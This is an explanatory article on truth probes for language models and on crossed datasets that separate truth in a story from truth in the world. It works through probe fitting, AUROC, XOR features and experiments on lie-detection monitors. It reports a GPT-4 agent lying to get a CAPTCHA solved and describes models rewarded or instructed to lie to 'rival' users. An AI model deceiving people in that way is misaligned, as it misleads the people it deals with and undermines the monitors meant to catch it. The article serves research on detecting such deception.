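# Crossed datasets for truth probes: separating truth in a context from truth in the world

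## What a truth probe is, and two things "true" can mean

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity and scores whether a statement in the text is true. Researchers want such probes because a model can write something false even when it has processed enough information to write something true. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a case that OpenAI documented, in which a GPT-4 agent got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to be a human with impaired vision. The agent had first written in its private reasoning that it should make up an excuse. A reliable truth probe would flag the claim as false even if nobody could see that reasoning.

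Most truth probes are trained on simple facts about the world and do well on them, but it is harder to say what they have learned. In a bare list of facts, a statement that is true in reality is usually also consistent with the surrounding text, something an honest speaker would assert, and something to which the model assigns a high probability. Crossed datasets deliberately separate these properties by including, for instance, statements that are true in a story and false in reality.

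### Activations, layers and where to read them

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of processing blocks called layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that many probing experiments use, each activation has 8,192 numbers.

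Because each vector depends on what came before, the activation at the end of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence and all the text before it. That earlier text can make "true" ambiguous.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the practice of fitting a simple classifier to the activations of one layer at a time. They compared their probes to thermometers because taking a reading doesn't change the network. However, a probe can find information in an activation that the model doesn't use. In the networks Alain and Bengio studied, classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. But *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of truth probe across several language models and found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

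Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which token to probe. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked for a verdict. They then reran it, replacing single activations with those from a second run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". As expected, swaps at the city name and at the very end of the prompt moved the model's answer towards "TRUE". Swaps at the statement's last word and full stop did too, so Marks and Tegmark read their probes there. However, in the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the same pattern appeared for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words. Other researchers average activations over all the tokens of a statement, or read the marker that closes the model's turn.

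### Fitting the probe

The procedure is short, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) sets it out. The experimenter feeds the model one statement at a time, stores the activation at the chosen layer, and pairs it with a label, 1 for true and 0 for false. A linear probe is then a list of weights $\theta$, as long as the activation $x$. Its score is the dot product $\theta^\top x$ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products), which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a number between 0 and 1:

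$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Logistic regression searches for the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \,\big],$$

a quantity that grows when the probe gives a true statement a low number or a false one a high number. The recipe in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) is typical: subtract the mean activation, fit on 70% of the statements for 1,000 steps with a penalty on large weights, and test on the other 30%.

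The difference of class means needs no search at all. Average the activations of the true statements to get $\mu^+$, average those of the false statements to get $\mu^-$, and subtract:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{mm}} = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with true statements at (3, 1) and (5, 1) and false ones at (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The class means are (4, 1) and (0, 2), so $\theta_{\mathrm{mm}}$ is their difference, (4, −1). The overall mean is (2, 1.5). A new statement at (3, 3) is at (1, 1.5) relative to that mean. Its score is 4 × 1 − 1 × 1.5 = 2.5, which is positive, so the probe classes it as true. The direction of $\theta$ is called the truth direction. Speaking of a single direction is a simplification, because *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) found that a second probe, forced to be perpendicular to the first, still beat chance.

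Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means to logistic regression. Logistic regression finds the boundary with the widest margin, and if another feature partly overlaps with truth, the fitted weights tilt away from that feature and no longer point along the direction in which truth varies. Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measuring how far the model's verdict moved, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the model's confidence in true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes fitted on statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

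Later papers differ on which method to use. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use class means because tuned probes transferred less well to new answer formats. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared both methods and chose logistic regression. Both methods depend entirely on the labels, so the ambiguity described below affects both.

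### AUROC

A probe's accuracy depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false", and a change of prompt can push all the scores up or down together. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that chat formatting alone does this. Most studies therefore report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one.

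Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false statements 0.9, −0.2 and −1.5. The true statement has the higher score in eight of the nine possible true–false pairs (the exception is 0.3 and 0.9), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. With a cut-off at zero, the probe classifies five of the six statements correctly. Adding 10 to every score makes the same cut-off class all six as true, but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

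An AUROC of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. Values below 0.5, which are common in this literature, mean that the ranking is backwards. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, warns against taking them as a sign that the model has lost or hidden the truth. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, so a probe that scores 0.1 measures something closely tied to truth, but with the wrong sign on the test items.

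### The usual training data

The standard material is short statements such as "The city of Beijing is in China", labelled by whether they are true in reality (world truth). An early and often reused collection is the True-False dataset, which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), it covers six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five, Azaria and Mitchell took true statements from reliable sources and made false ones by replacing part of the statement. For the scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote both the true and the false statements, and two people checked them.

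Marks and Tegmark controlled their "cities" set more carefully. They took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, dropped any that shared a name with another, and wrote one true and one false statement for each from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]". They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Otherwise, a sentence ending in "China" would be true more often than not, and a probe could score well by detecting the word "China". This is a small-scale form of crossing, which takes a property that correlates with the label and makes the two independent.

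The experimenter normally shows the model each statement with no text before it. Marks and Tegmark say that by truth in this setting they mean factuality. They set aside cases such as a model that places Paris in Egypt because it was asked to "answer this question incorrectly". They also concede that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from similar properties such as "commonly believed".

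### A story in which Paris is the capital of Italy

Now put some text in front of the statement:

> Paris had been the capital of Italy for thirty years, and the capital of France had been Lyon. Every Monday the Spanish ambassador wrote home to Madrid, the capital of Spain.

One more sentence follows the story, and the probe reads the activation at that sentence's full stop. "Paris is the capital of Italy" is true in the story but false in reality, and "Paris is the capital of France" is the reverse. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is true in both, and "Madrid is the capital of Italy" is false in both. Truth in context means truth given the story, premise, document or role that the prompt sets up, and it differs from truth in the world for the first two sentences.

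Some datasets already make this distinction. TruthEval, which *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) uses to test models' answers, marks "Santa Claus lives in the North Pole" as "Yes in fiction". Ying and colleagues count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, classifying it as fictional truth, and found that probes fitted on any one of their five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, carried over well to the others. So a probe fitted on facts about the world ranks sentences about Frodo by whether they fit the novel, although none of them describes anything that happened. This counts against the idea that the probe tracks world truth in a strict sense. It does not show that the probe would match a story that contradicts the facts, because the false Frodo sentences are no truer in reality than the true ones.

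Ordinary training data cannot determine which kind of truth a probe tracks. The labels affect $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ only by sorting the activations into two groups. When statements stand alone, with no story to contradict reality, labelling by world truth and labelling by truth in context produce the same groups and therefore the same probe. Logistic regression also gives the same probe under either labelling. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. Testing on held-out statements of the same kind does not help, because the labels agree there too.

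Training a probe on more varied data helps separate the two senses of "true" only if the data includes items on which they disagree. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a probe fitted on the question set TruthfulQA was right 82% of the time on that set but only 54% on eight others, where guessing gives 50%. Fitting on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unseen kinds of task to about 70%. Some of those datasets test answers against a supplied text and others against general knowledge, but such a mixture need not include any item on which the text and the world conflict.

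The distinction matters when a probe is used to read a model's own assessment of a claim while the model is doing something other than stating facts. Suppose the model is continuing the Paris story. A probe that reads truth in context will score "Paris is the capital of Italy" as true, so it can't show whether the model would treat the claim as true outside the story. A monitor needs to find this out when the model is summarising a forged report or playing a conspiracy theorist. A checker that looks for summaries unfaithful to their source needs truth in context instead, and a probe for truth in the world would give it misleading results.

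von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, give the monitor's target a definition that one can test. A model's default belief is the answer it gives consistently as its ordinary assistant, with no incentive to say otherwise, and they check it by sampling five answers to each question.

Context can shift probe scores. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction on plain yes/no questions and then told the model that it was opposite day. Within a few exchanges, false answers scored higher than true ones. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even irrelevant text substantially shifts a statement's position along such directions. One reason may be how the directions arise. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025),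 in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to occur near other true ones and false statements near other false ones. The model learned to separate the two because this improved its predictions of later text. If large models acquire their truth signal in the same way, the signal partly reflects the model's guess about what kind of text it is processing, and we would expect a story to affect it.

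### Rival cues

Truth in context is one of several properties that a probe may pick up in place of world truth. The main candidates, with the Paris story as the example, are these:

- Truth in context: the probe scores "Paris is the capital of Italy" high because the story has established it.
- A character's belief: the probe scores a statement by whether the character the model is playing would hold it, even if the character never says it aloud.
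- Compliance with instructions: the probe responds to whether an answer does what the prompt asked, so that a wrong answer on request looks like a true one.
- Likelihood: the probe responds to how probable the words are at that point in the text, a cue that Marks and Tegmark tested for with a separate set of nonfactual sentences.
- Familiarity: the probe responds to whether the model has stored knowledge about the subject, which *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues is most of what internal "truthfulness" signals reflect.

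Several of these can apply to a single sentence. If the prompt asks the model to continue the story in the voice of an Italian senator, then "Paris is the capital of Italy" is true in context, the senator believes it, it complies with the request, and it is probably the more likely continuation. A probe that scores this sentence highly is not tracking only truth in the world, but it could be tracking any of those four properties.

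## The crossed design and what each explanation predicts

A researcher can find out which property a probe tracks by testing it on sentences for which the properties differ. A crossed dataset contains every combination of two properties' values. Truth in the world and truth in the Paris story have four combinations, or cells, and each of the four sentences that followed the story fills a different cell.

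| Sentence after the story | World truth, $W$ | Truth in context, $C$ | $W \times C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is the capital of Spain | true, +1 | true, +1 | +1 |
| Paris is the capital of France | true, +1 | false, −1 | −1 |
| Paris is the capital of Italy | false, −1 | true, +1 | −1 |
| Madrid is the capital of Italy | false, −1 | false, −1 | +1 |

The Madrid sentences are aligned items, because each has the same truth value in the story and in the world. The Paris sentences are opposed items, because each is true in one and false in the other. A probe for world truth should score "Paris is the capital of France" above "Paris is the capital of Italy", and a probe for truth in context should do the reverse. Both should score "Madrid is the capital of Spain" above "Madrid is the capital of Italy", so we can't use the Madrid sentences to distinguish the two probes.

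### Breaking a score into parts

A real probe may respond to both properties in some proportion. To measure the proportion, write its score as

$$s = aW + bC + gWC + \varepsilon.$$

Here $a$ is how strongly the score depends on world truth, $b$ on truth in context, and $g$ on whether the two agree. The noise term $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that varies from sentence to sentence. A probe may also add a constant to every score, but that doesn't change the ranking.

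This assumes very little about the probe, because the four numbers $a$, $b$, $g$ and the constant can reproduce any four average scores exactly. A researcher can also calculate these numbers from the averages. For example, $a$ is the sum of the averages for the two cells that are true in the world, minus the sum for the two that are false, all divided by four.

On aligned items $C = W$ and $WC = 1$, so the formula becomes

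$$s = (a+b)\,W + g + \varepsilon.$$

Only the sum $a+b$ affects how the probe ranks these items. A probe that tracks only truth in the world ($a=1$, $b=0$), one that tracks only truth in the context ($a=0$, $b=1$), and one that tracks both ($a=0.4$, $b=0.6$) all produce the same scores. This is the aliasing described earlier, and adding more aligned items would not remove it.

### What opposed items reveal

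On opposed items $C = -W$ and $WC = -1$, so

$$s = (a-b)\,W - g + \varepsilon.$$

The average score of the world-true items minus that of the world-false items is now $2(a-b)$. This difference is 2 for the pure world reader, −2 for the pure context reader, and −0.4 for the mixture.

Turning a gap into an AUROC takes an assumption about the noise. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Pick one world-true and one world-false item at random. The difference between their scores averages $\Delta$, the gap, and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, because the noise of both items contributes. The chance that the true item scores higher is therefore

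$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For the mixture with $a=0.4$, $b=0.6$ and $g=0$, the aligned gap is 2 and the AUROC is $\Phi(1.41)$, about 0.92. The opposed gap is −0.4 and the AUROC is $\Phi(-0.28)$, about 0.39. The same calculation for other mixtures gives:

| $a$ | $b$ | Aligned items | Opposed items, against world truth | Opposed items, against truth in context |
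|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The last two columns add up to 1 in every row, and this does not depend on the normal distribution. Every opposed item that is true in the world is false in the context, and vice versa. So when a probe ranks a true and a false item correctly by one standard, it ranks them wrongly by the other, and the two AUROCs must sum to 1 if ties count as half. Jayabahu proves this for the labels in an experiment described below and checks it on 751 combinations of model configuration and layer. The largest deviation was about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error. As Jayabahu points out, the check tests only the code, since the result follows from the labels alone.

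A below-chance score on opposed items is therefore evidence that the probe leans towards the rival property. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because it could come from a probe that mixes the two properties equally or from one that has stopped working. The equal mixture still scores well on aligned items, so researchers need both halves of the dataset to distinguish the two.

Some studies score probes on opposed items alone, using the result as a scale between two readings. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt features a character called Alice and wrongly when it features Bob. In one analysis they computed AUROC only on questions where Alice and Bob disagree. A score of 1 there means the probe follows Alice's correct knowledge, and 0 means it follows Bob's errors.

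The explanations can also predict how a probe's score for a statement changes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* considers the case where the experimenter negates a premise that comes before the statement. If the model goes by what the text states, it should treat the negated premise as false, and the score should change accordingly. If the model relies on its own assessment of the premise, the negation should not affect the score. The paper turns each prediction into an error score to compare the two explanations on the same prompts.

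### How a probe acquires its mixture

The labels of aligned items fix only $a+b$, so the split between $a$ and $b$ must come from the model's activations and the fitting method. A small example shows how. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the sentence is true in the world and −1 if it is false. The second is 1.5 if the sentence is true in the context and −1.5 if it is false. The four sentences then have these activations:

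- Madrid is the capital of Spain: (1, 1.5)
- Madrid is the capital of Italy: (−1, −1.5)
- Paris is the capital of France: (1, −1.5)
- Paris is the capital of Italy: (−1, 1.5)

A difference-of-means probe fitted to the Madrid sentences, labelled by world truth, has weights (1, 1.5) − (−1, −1.5) = (2, 3). It gives "Paris is the capital of France" a score of 2 × 1 + 3 × (−1.5) = −2.5 and "Paris is the capital of Italy" a score of +2.5. The probe ranks the false sentence higher, even though all the labels are world truth and the activations contain a perfect signal for it.

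The reversal happened because the context signal was stronger than the world signal, and even a small difference in strength is enough. When the two signals are perpendicular, as they are here, the difference of means weights each by its own strength, and scoring multiplies by that strength again. The ratio of $a$ to $b$ is then the ratio of the squared strengths, 1 to 2.25 in this example. A context signal only 1.22 times as strong as the world signal would give the mixture with $a=0.4$ and $b=0.6$. Logistic regression can learn a different mixture from the same activations because it also adapts to the noise.

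### Testing a finished probe and training a new one

A researcher can test an existing probe by keeping its weights fixed, scoring items from all four cells with it, and estimating its $a$ and $b$ from the scores. This is the relevant test if someone proposes to use that particular probe as a monitor.

The same researcher could instead fit a new probe on all four cells. In the example above, the average activation is (1, 0) for the two world-true sentences and (−1, 0) for the two world-false sentences, so the weights are (2, 0) and the context signal cancels out. This probe ranks all four sentences correctly by world truth. Labelling the same sentences by truth in context gives a probe for that property instead, with weights (0, 3).

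If a new probe fitted on all four cells succeeds, some direction in the activations separates world truth from falsehood even when the context disagrees. This does not show that an earlier probe had found that direction. An earlier probe can also fail even though such a direction exists. The new probe needs its own test on fresh opposed items, preferably from stories it has not seen. Fitting on four cells removes only the cue that the design varied. If the world-true sentences in the new data are also more probable as text, the probe can still rely on probability, so the items have to be written to keep such cues out.

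### The product term and the exclusive-or question

The remaining term in the formula, $gWC$, depends only on whether the context and the world agree. A model might well represent the clash between "Paris is the capital of Italy" and most of its training text, and a probe could pick this up. The term adds $g$ to every aligned item and subtracts $g$ from every opposed item, so it doesn't change the ranking within either half, but it matters when both halves share one cut-off. For example, a probe with $a=1$, $b=0$ and $g=0.5$ gives the true and false Madrid sentences average scores of 1.5 and −0.5, and a cut-off halfway between them is 0.5. "Paris is the capital of France" also averages 0.5, so the probe would call sentences like it false half the time, even though its AUROC is 0.92 within each half.

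Products of this kind also explain an earlier failure of truth probes. *Truth is Universal* models the activation of a statement about a given topic as

$$\mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ carries the product of truth and polarity, and it ranked true statements above false ones almost perfectly when they were affirmative and almost perfectly backwards when they were negated. If all the training statements are affirmative, $p$ never changes and the probe finds some blend of $t_G$ and $t_P$. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) separates the two with a crossed design in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. It puts each fact in four forms, subtracts false from true for the affirmative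 forms and again for the negated forms, and then takes the sum of the two differences for the general direction and their difference for the polarity direction.

The product of two ±1 properties is +1 when both or neither hold, which makes it their exclusive-or (XOR) with the sign reversed. Truth in context is such a product, because $C = W \times (WC)$. On aligned items the agreement $WC$ is always +1, so $W$ and its product with the agreement have the same value. The same is true of any other property that never changes in the training data. If every training sentence is about geography, "true" and "true, with the answer reversed for anything that isn't geography" fit the data equally well. How much this matters depends on whether models represent such combinations in a form that a linear probe can find.

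Models have no obvious reason to represent the XOR of two properties linearly. If a model represents the properties along two perpendicular directions, their four combinations are the corners of a square. The XOR is true at one pair of diagonally opposite corners and false at the other, and no straight line separates the pairs. For a linear probe to read the XOR, the model has to compute it and store it along a third direction. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers in the debate, had suggested that models often do this anyway. Marks (2024) set out to prove him wrong in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, but concluded that Shah was right.

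Marks took the statements about cities from *The Geometry of Truth*, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B could detect, with near-perfect accuracy, whether a statement had exactly one of two properties, beginning with "Alice" and containing "not". This combination, the XOR of the two properties, has no obvious use. Another version appended "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", with similar results. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the XOR probe did no better than the 75% accuracy a probe can reach from the two separate properties, so the ability seems to come from training.

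A designer can cross truth with one or two properties, but ten yes/no properties would need 1,024 cells, so some properties will be held constant in training. If the XOR direction is as strong as the truth direction, a probe should drop to 50% accuracy when one of those properties changes, but this usually does not happen. Marks found that a probe trained only on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, though transfer from plain to negated statements was much worse.

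Commenters on Marks's post proposed that models represent basic properties more strongly than combinations of them, so the combinations have little influence on the probe. Contributions to the score are proportional to squared strength, so if truth is twice as strong as its XOR with some other property, they contribute in the ratio 4 to 1. The probe then separates true from false by an amount proportional to 4 + 1 = 5 on the training data and 4 − 1 = 3, with the same sign, after the other property flips.

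*Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a possible reason for the difference, from a toy network trained to compute the logical "and" of pairs of inputs. A linear probe could read both a single input and the XOR of two inputs from the network's neurons, but it used larger weights for the XOR. The weights on four groups of neurons were 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3 for the single input, and 0, 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3 for the XOR. Their squares add up to about 46 and 267, so a fitting method that penalises squared weights will favour the single input. However, the preference may reverse with some settings and a penalty on absolute weights.

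Truth in context is a more serious rival explanation than most XORs because representing it helps a model predict text. In the discussion of Marks's post, the participants agreed that "true according to Alice" is much more natural for a language model to track than "true" XOR "banana", since Alice's beliefs help predict what she will say next. A model likewise needs to track what is true in a story to continue it. Odd combinations are probably weak, but we can't assume the same of story truth, so the opposed items are worth writing.

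### A demonstration: the ally and the rival

Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* tests this logic in a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. To keep the answer's wording from revealing the bit, each trial has its own code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model replies with one letter.

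The secret bit serves as $W$, and the answer the game prescribes serves as $C$. The two are always equal on ally trials and always opposite on rival trials. A probe fitted on ally trials therefore has the same weights whether its training labels are the secret bit or the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, by rewarding it: +1 for a true answer to an ally and −1 for a false one, +1.5 for a false answer to a rival and −2 for a true one. The trained model lied to rivals on every trial. Logistic regression probes then read the activation at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. One kind of probe saw only ally trials, about 350 of them, and the other saw 700 trials with both roles. Jayabahu labelled all of them by the secret bit and scored both kinds of probe on about 150 held-out rival trials. The same comparison on other models, some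 trained by reward and some merely instructed to deceive rivals, gave these AUROCs at the final layer:

| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
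| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first four rows, the ally-fitted probe ranks almost every pair of rival trials backwards. The mixed-fitted probe shows that the model still represented the bit in a form a linear probe could read, though someone who took the ally-fitted probe for a truth probe might conclude that it had stopped doing so. The mixed-fitted probe was fitted on rival trials as well as ally trials, and on about twice as many examples. Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two differences.

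The models in the last two rows had learned to give rivals one fixed value whatever the bit was, so their answers to rivals were false about half the time. Their ally-fitted probes did not invert, although the labels were aliased in the same way as for the other models. So aliasing does not determine which property a probe reads, and a probe fitted on aliased labels does not always invert.

#### Where in the network the reversal happens

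In one Gemma run the ally-fitted probe's AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and was 0.000 from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. In the other two runs the probe was intact at layer 16 but had fallen to about 0.86 by layer 24. The rewarded Llama model's probe reached 1.000 only at layers 10 to 13 of 32 and scored 0.000 at layers 18 to 21. The same labels and fitting method thus gave a good truth probe in the middle of the network and a reversed one near the end, where the activations are closer to the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues similarly found that when the model answered wrongly, their middle-layer probes usually followed the correct answer, while probes at later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

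The angle between the two probes' directions also changes with depth. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was above 0.95 in Gemma's early layers and 0.55 at layer 32. If the mixed fit had merely flipped the ally-fitted probe's sign, the cosine would have been −1. The probes (2, 3) and (2, 0) in the two-number example above also have a cosine of 0.55, and the first one also reverses on opposed items. However, the example does not match the Mistral result. Mistral's cosine was 0.59 at its final layer, where the example would predict a reversal, but the measured AUROC was 0.969.

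#### Refitting the probe for each prompt

In a second experiment, Jayabahu varied only the system prompt, giving Llama-3.1-8B fifteen sets of instructions about how to treat rivals in a version of the game where the model answers with the digit itself. For fourteen of the prompts, the experiment compared two probes on rival trials, one refitted on that prompt's ally trials and one fitted on the reference prompt and then frozen. The frozen probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. The refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which taken alone looks as if some prompts made the model reverse its representation.

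On one prompt, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. This is aliasing with real activations, because the probes were equally accurate on aligned items but gave nearly opposite readings of opposed ones. The model's behaviour did not predict which reading a refitted probe would give. On two prompts the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

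Refitting a probe can be better than freezing it, because a frozen probe tests only whether the old direction still works, while a refitted probe tests whether any direction does. Jayabahu fitted a mixed probe on the standard game and applied it unchanged to a version where the model had to work out the bit. The frozen probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on the rewarded Gemma model, while a refitted probe reached 1.000 by layer 24.

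#### A bit that the model has to work out

In the main game the prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed-fitted probe might be reading a stored copy of a word from the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts that never state the bit. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Other prompts use "more than", so the bit is the XOR of which queue is longer and which rule applies. In the rewarded Gemma model, a mixed-fitted probe could read the stated bit by layer 4. In an instructed Gemma model, a mixed-fitted probe was at chance on the inferred bit through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. The delay is evidence that the probe was not reading a stored copy of a word from the prompt.

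In the same experiment, linear probes at layers 8 and 16 recovered both the longer queue and the rule with an AUROC of 1.000, while the probe for their XOR scored 0.442 and 0.530. So Marks's XOR finding does not hold for every pair of properties at every layer, at least in this model. When Jayabahu fitted a probe on prompts that all used one rule, it reached 1.000 at layer 8, but at layers 16 and 20 it scored 0.000 on prompts with the other rule. With the rule held constant, "the bit is 1" and "the first queue is longer" were the same label, and the probe had learned the second.

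Finally, a model need not use a bit that a probe can read. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the activations of the instructed Gemma model at layer 32 and counted how often the model told rivals the truth when the bit was 1. Over the range of doses, that rate varied between 16% and 93% with the ally-fitted direction, but only between 37% and 52% with the mixed-fitted direction, which was better at reading the bit.

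## Building the items: labels, matching and checks

The designer of a crossed dataset can control truth in context more freely than truth in the world. "Paris is the capital of Italy" can be true in one story and false in another, but the designer can't make it true in the world. We can therefore measure the effect of truth in context by comparing the same sentence after two different stories, which keeps its wording fixed. To measure the effect of world truth, we have to compare different sentences, and any other difference between them may also affect the score, so much of the work is in matching the sentences. The procedure below starts from one fact, that Paris is the capital of France.

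### From one fact to four sentences

The first check is whether the model knows the fact. If it doesn't, its activations carry no information about the fact's world truth, so even a good probe may miss it. The direct way to check is to ask for the capital of France several times with no story in front, much as von Klinski and colleagues do to establish a default belief. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* describes a filter that needs less compute, based on perplexity, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The researchers compute perplexity for the true sentence and for versions containing every other value in the dataset, and keep the fact only if the true sentence is among the lowest 10%. They warn that models often give similar perplexity to sentences that were in their training data and sentences that were not.

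Next, pair the fact with another of the same kind and let the two cities trade countries:

- Paris is the capital of France (true)
- Rome is the capital of Italy (true)
- Paris is the capital of Italy (false)
- Rome is the capital of France (false)

Each city and each country occurs once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so no single word predicts the label. The sentences also match in length and in how common their names are. Suppose a probe's score $s$ includes a contribution from the city and another from the country, on top of the world-truth term $aW$ from the earlier formula. Then

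$$\big(s_{\text{Paris, France}} + s_{\text{Rome, Italy}}\big) - \big(s_{\text{Paris, Italy}} + s_{\text{Rome, France}}\big) = 4a,$$

because each city's and each country's contribution is added once and subtracted once.

Cues that depend on the pairing do not cancel. "Paris" occurs near "France" more often than near "Italy", so the true sentences are also more probable. A plausible partner narrows this gap, so Italy is a better choice here than Fiji. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* criticises the True-False dataset for false statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". The paper's new version of the dataset keeps only false sentences whose perplexity is below 1.1 times that of the true one. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, a probe trained on the original data classified 79% of the original animal statements correctly, but only 58% of the new ones. Some facts have few possible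 partners. For example, an element's standard state can only be solid, liquid or gas.

Finally, each sentence needs a negated version, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", which reverses both labels. Probes fitted only on affirmative sentences can classify true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, this happened at layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, although the probe was already nearly perfect on affirmative sentences at those layers.

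### Two items that share their stories

The four sentences need a story in which Paris and Rome have changed places:

> Italy's capital had been Paris for thirty years, and France's had been Rome. Spain's capital was Madrid, and Portugal's was Lisbon.

After this story, all four sentences are opposed items. They also need a story that leaves France and Italy alone, and this can come from a second item, built in the same way from Spain and Portugal:

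> Lisbon had been the capital of Spain for thirty years, and Madrid the capital of Portugal. Paris was the capital of France, and Rome was the capital of Italy.

| Sentence | In the world | After the Paris–Rome story | After the Madrid–Lisbon story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true | false | true |
| Rome is the capital of Italy | true | false | true |
| Paris is the capital of Italy | false | true | false |
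| Rome is the capital of France | false | true | false |

Moving from the Madrid–Lisbon story to the Paris–Rome story makes "Paris is the capital of Italy" true in context and "Paris is the capital of France" false in context. If the new story also raises both sentences' scores by the same amount, subtracting the France sentence's change in score from the Italy sentence's removes that shared increase and leaves $4b$, where $b$ is the weight on truth in context.

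Two items share each story, which precedes aligned sentences from one and opposed sentences from the other. If aligned sentences instead followed realistic stories and opposed sentences followed stories with invented facts, a probe could tell the two halves apart by the story alone. Von Klinski and colleagues faced a similar problem because every false answer in their data followed a persona's system prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant's. They built a second version with true and false answers after the persona prompt. Ying and colleagues also put true and false statements after the same instruction to pretend to be dishonest.

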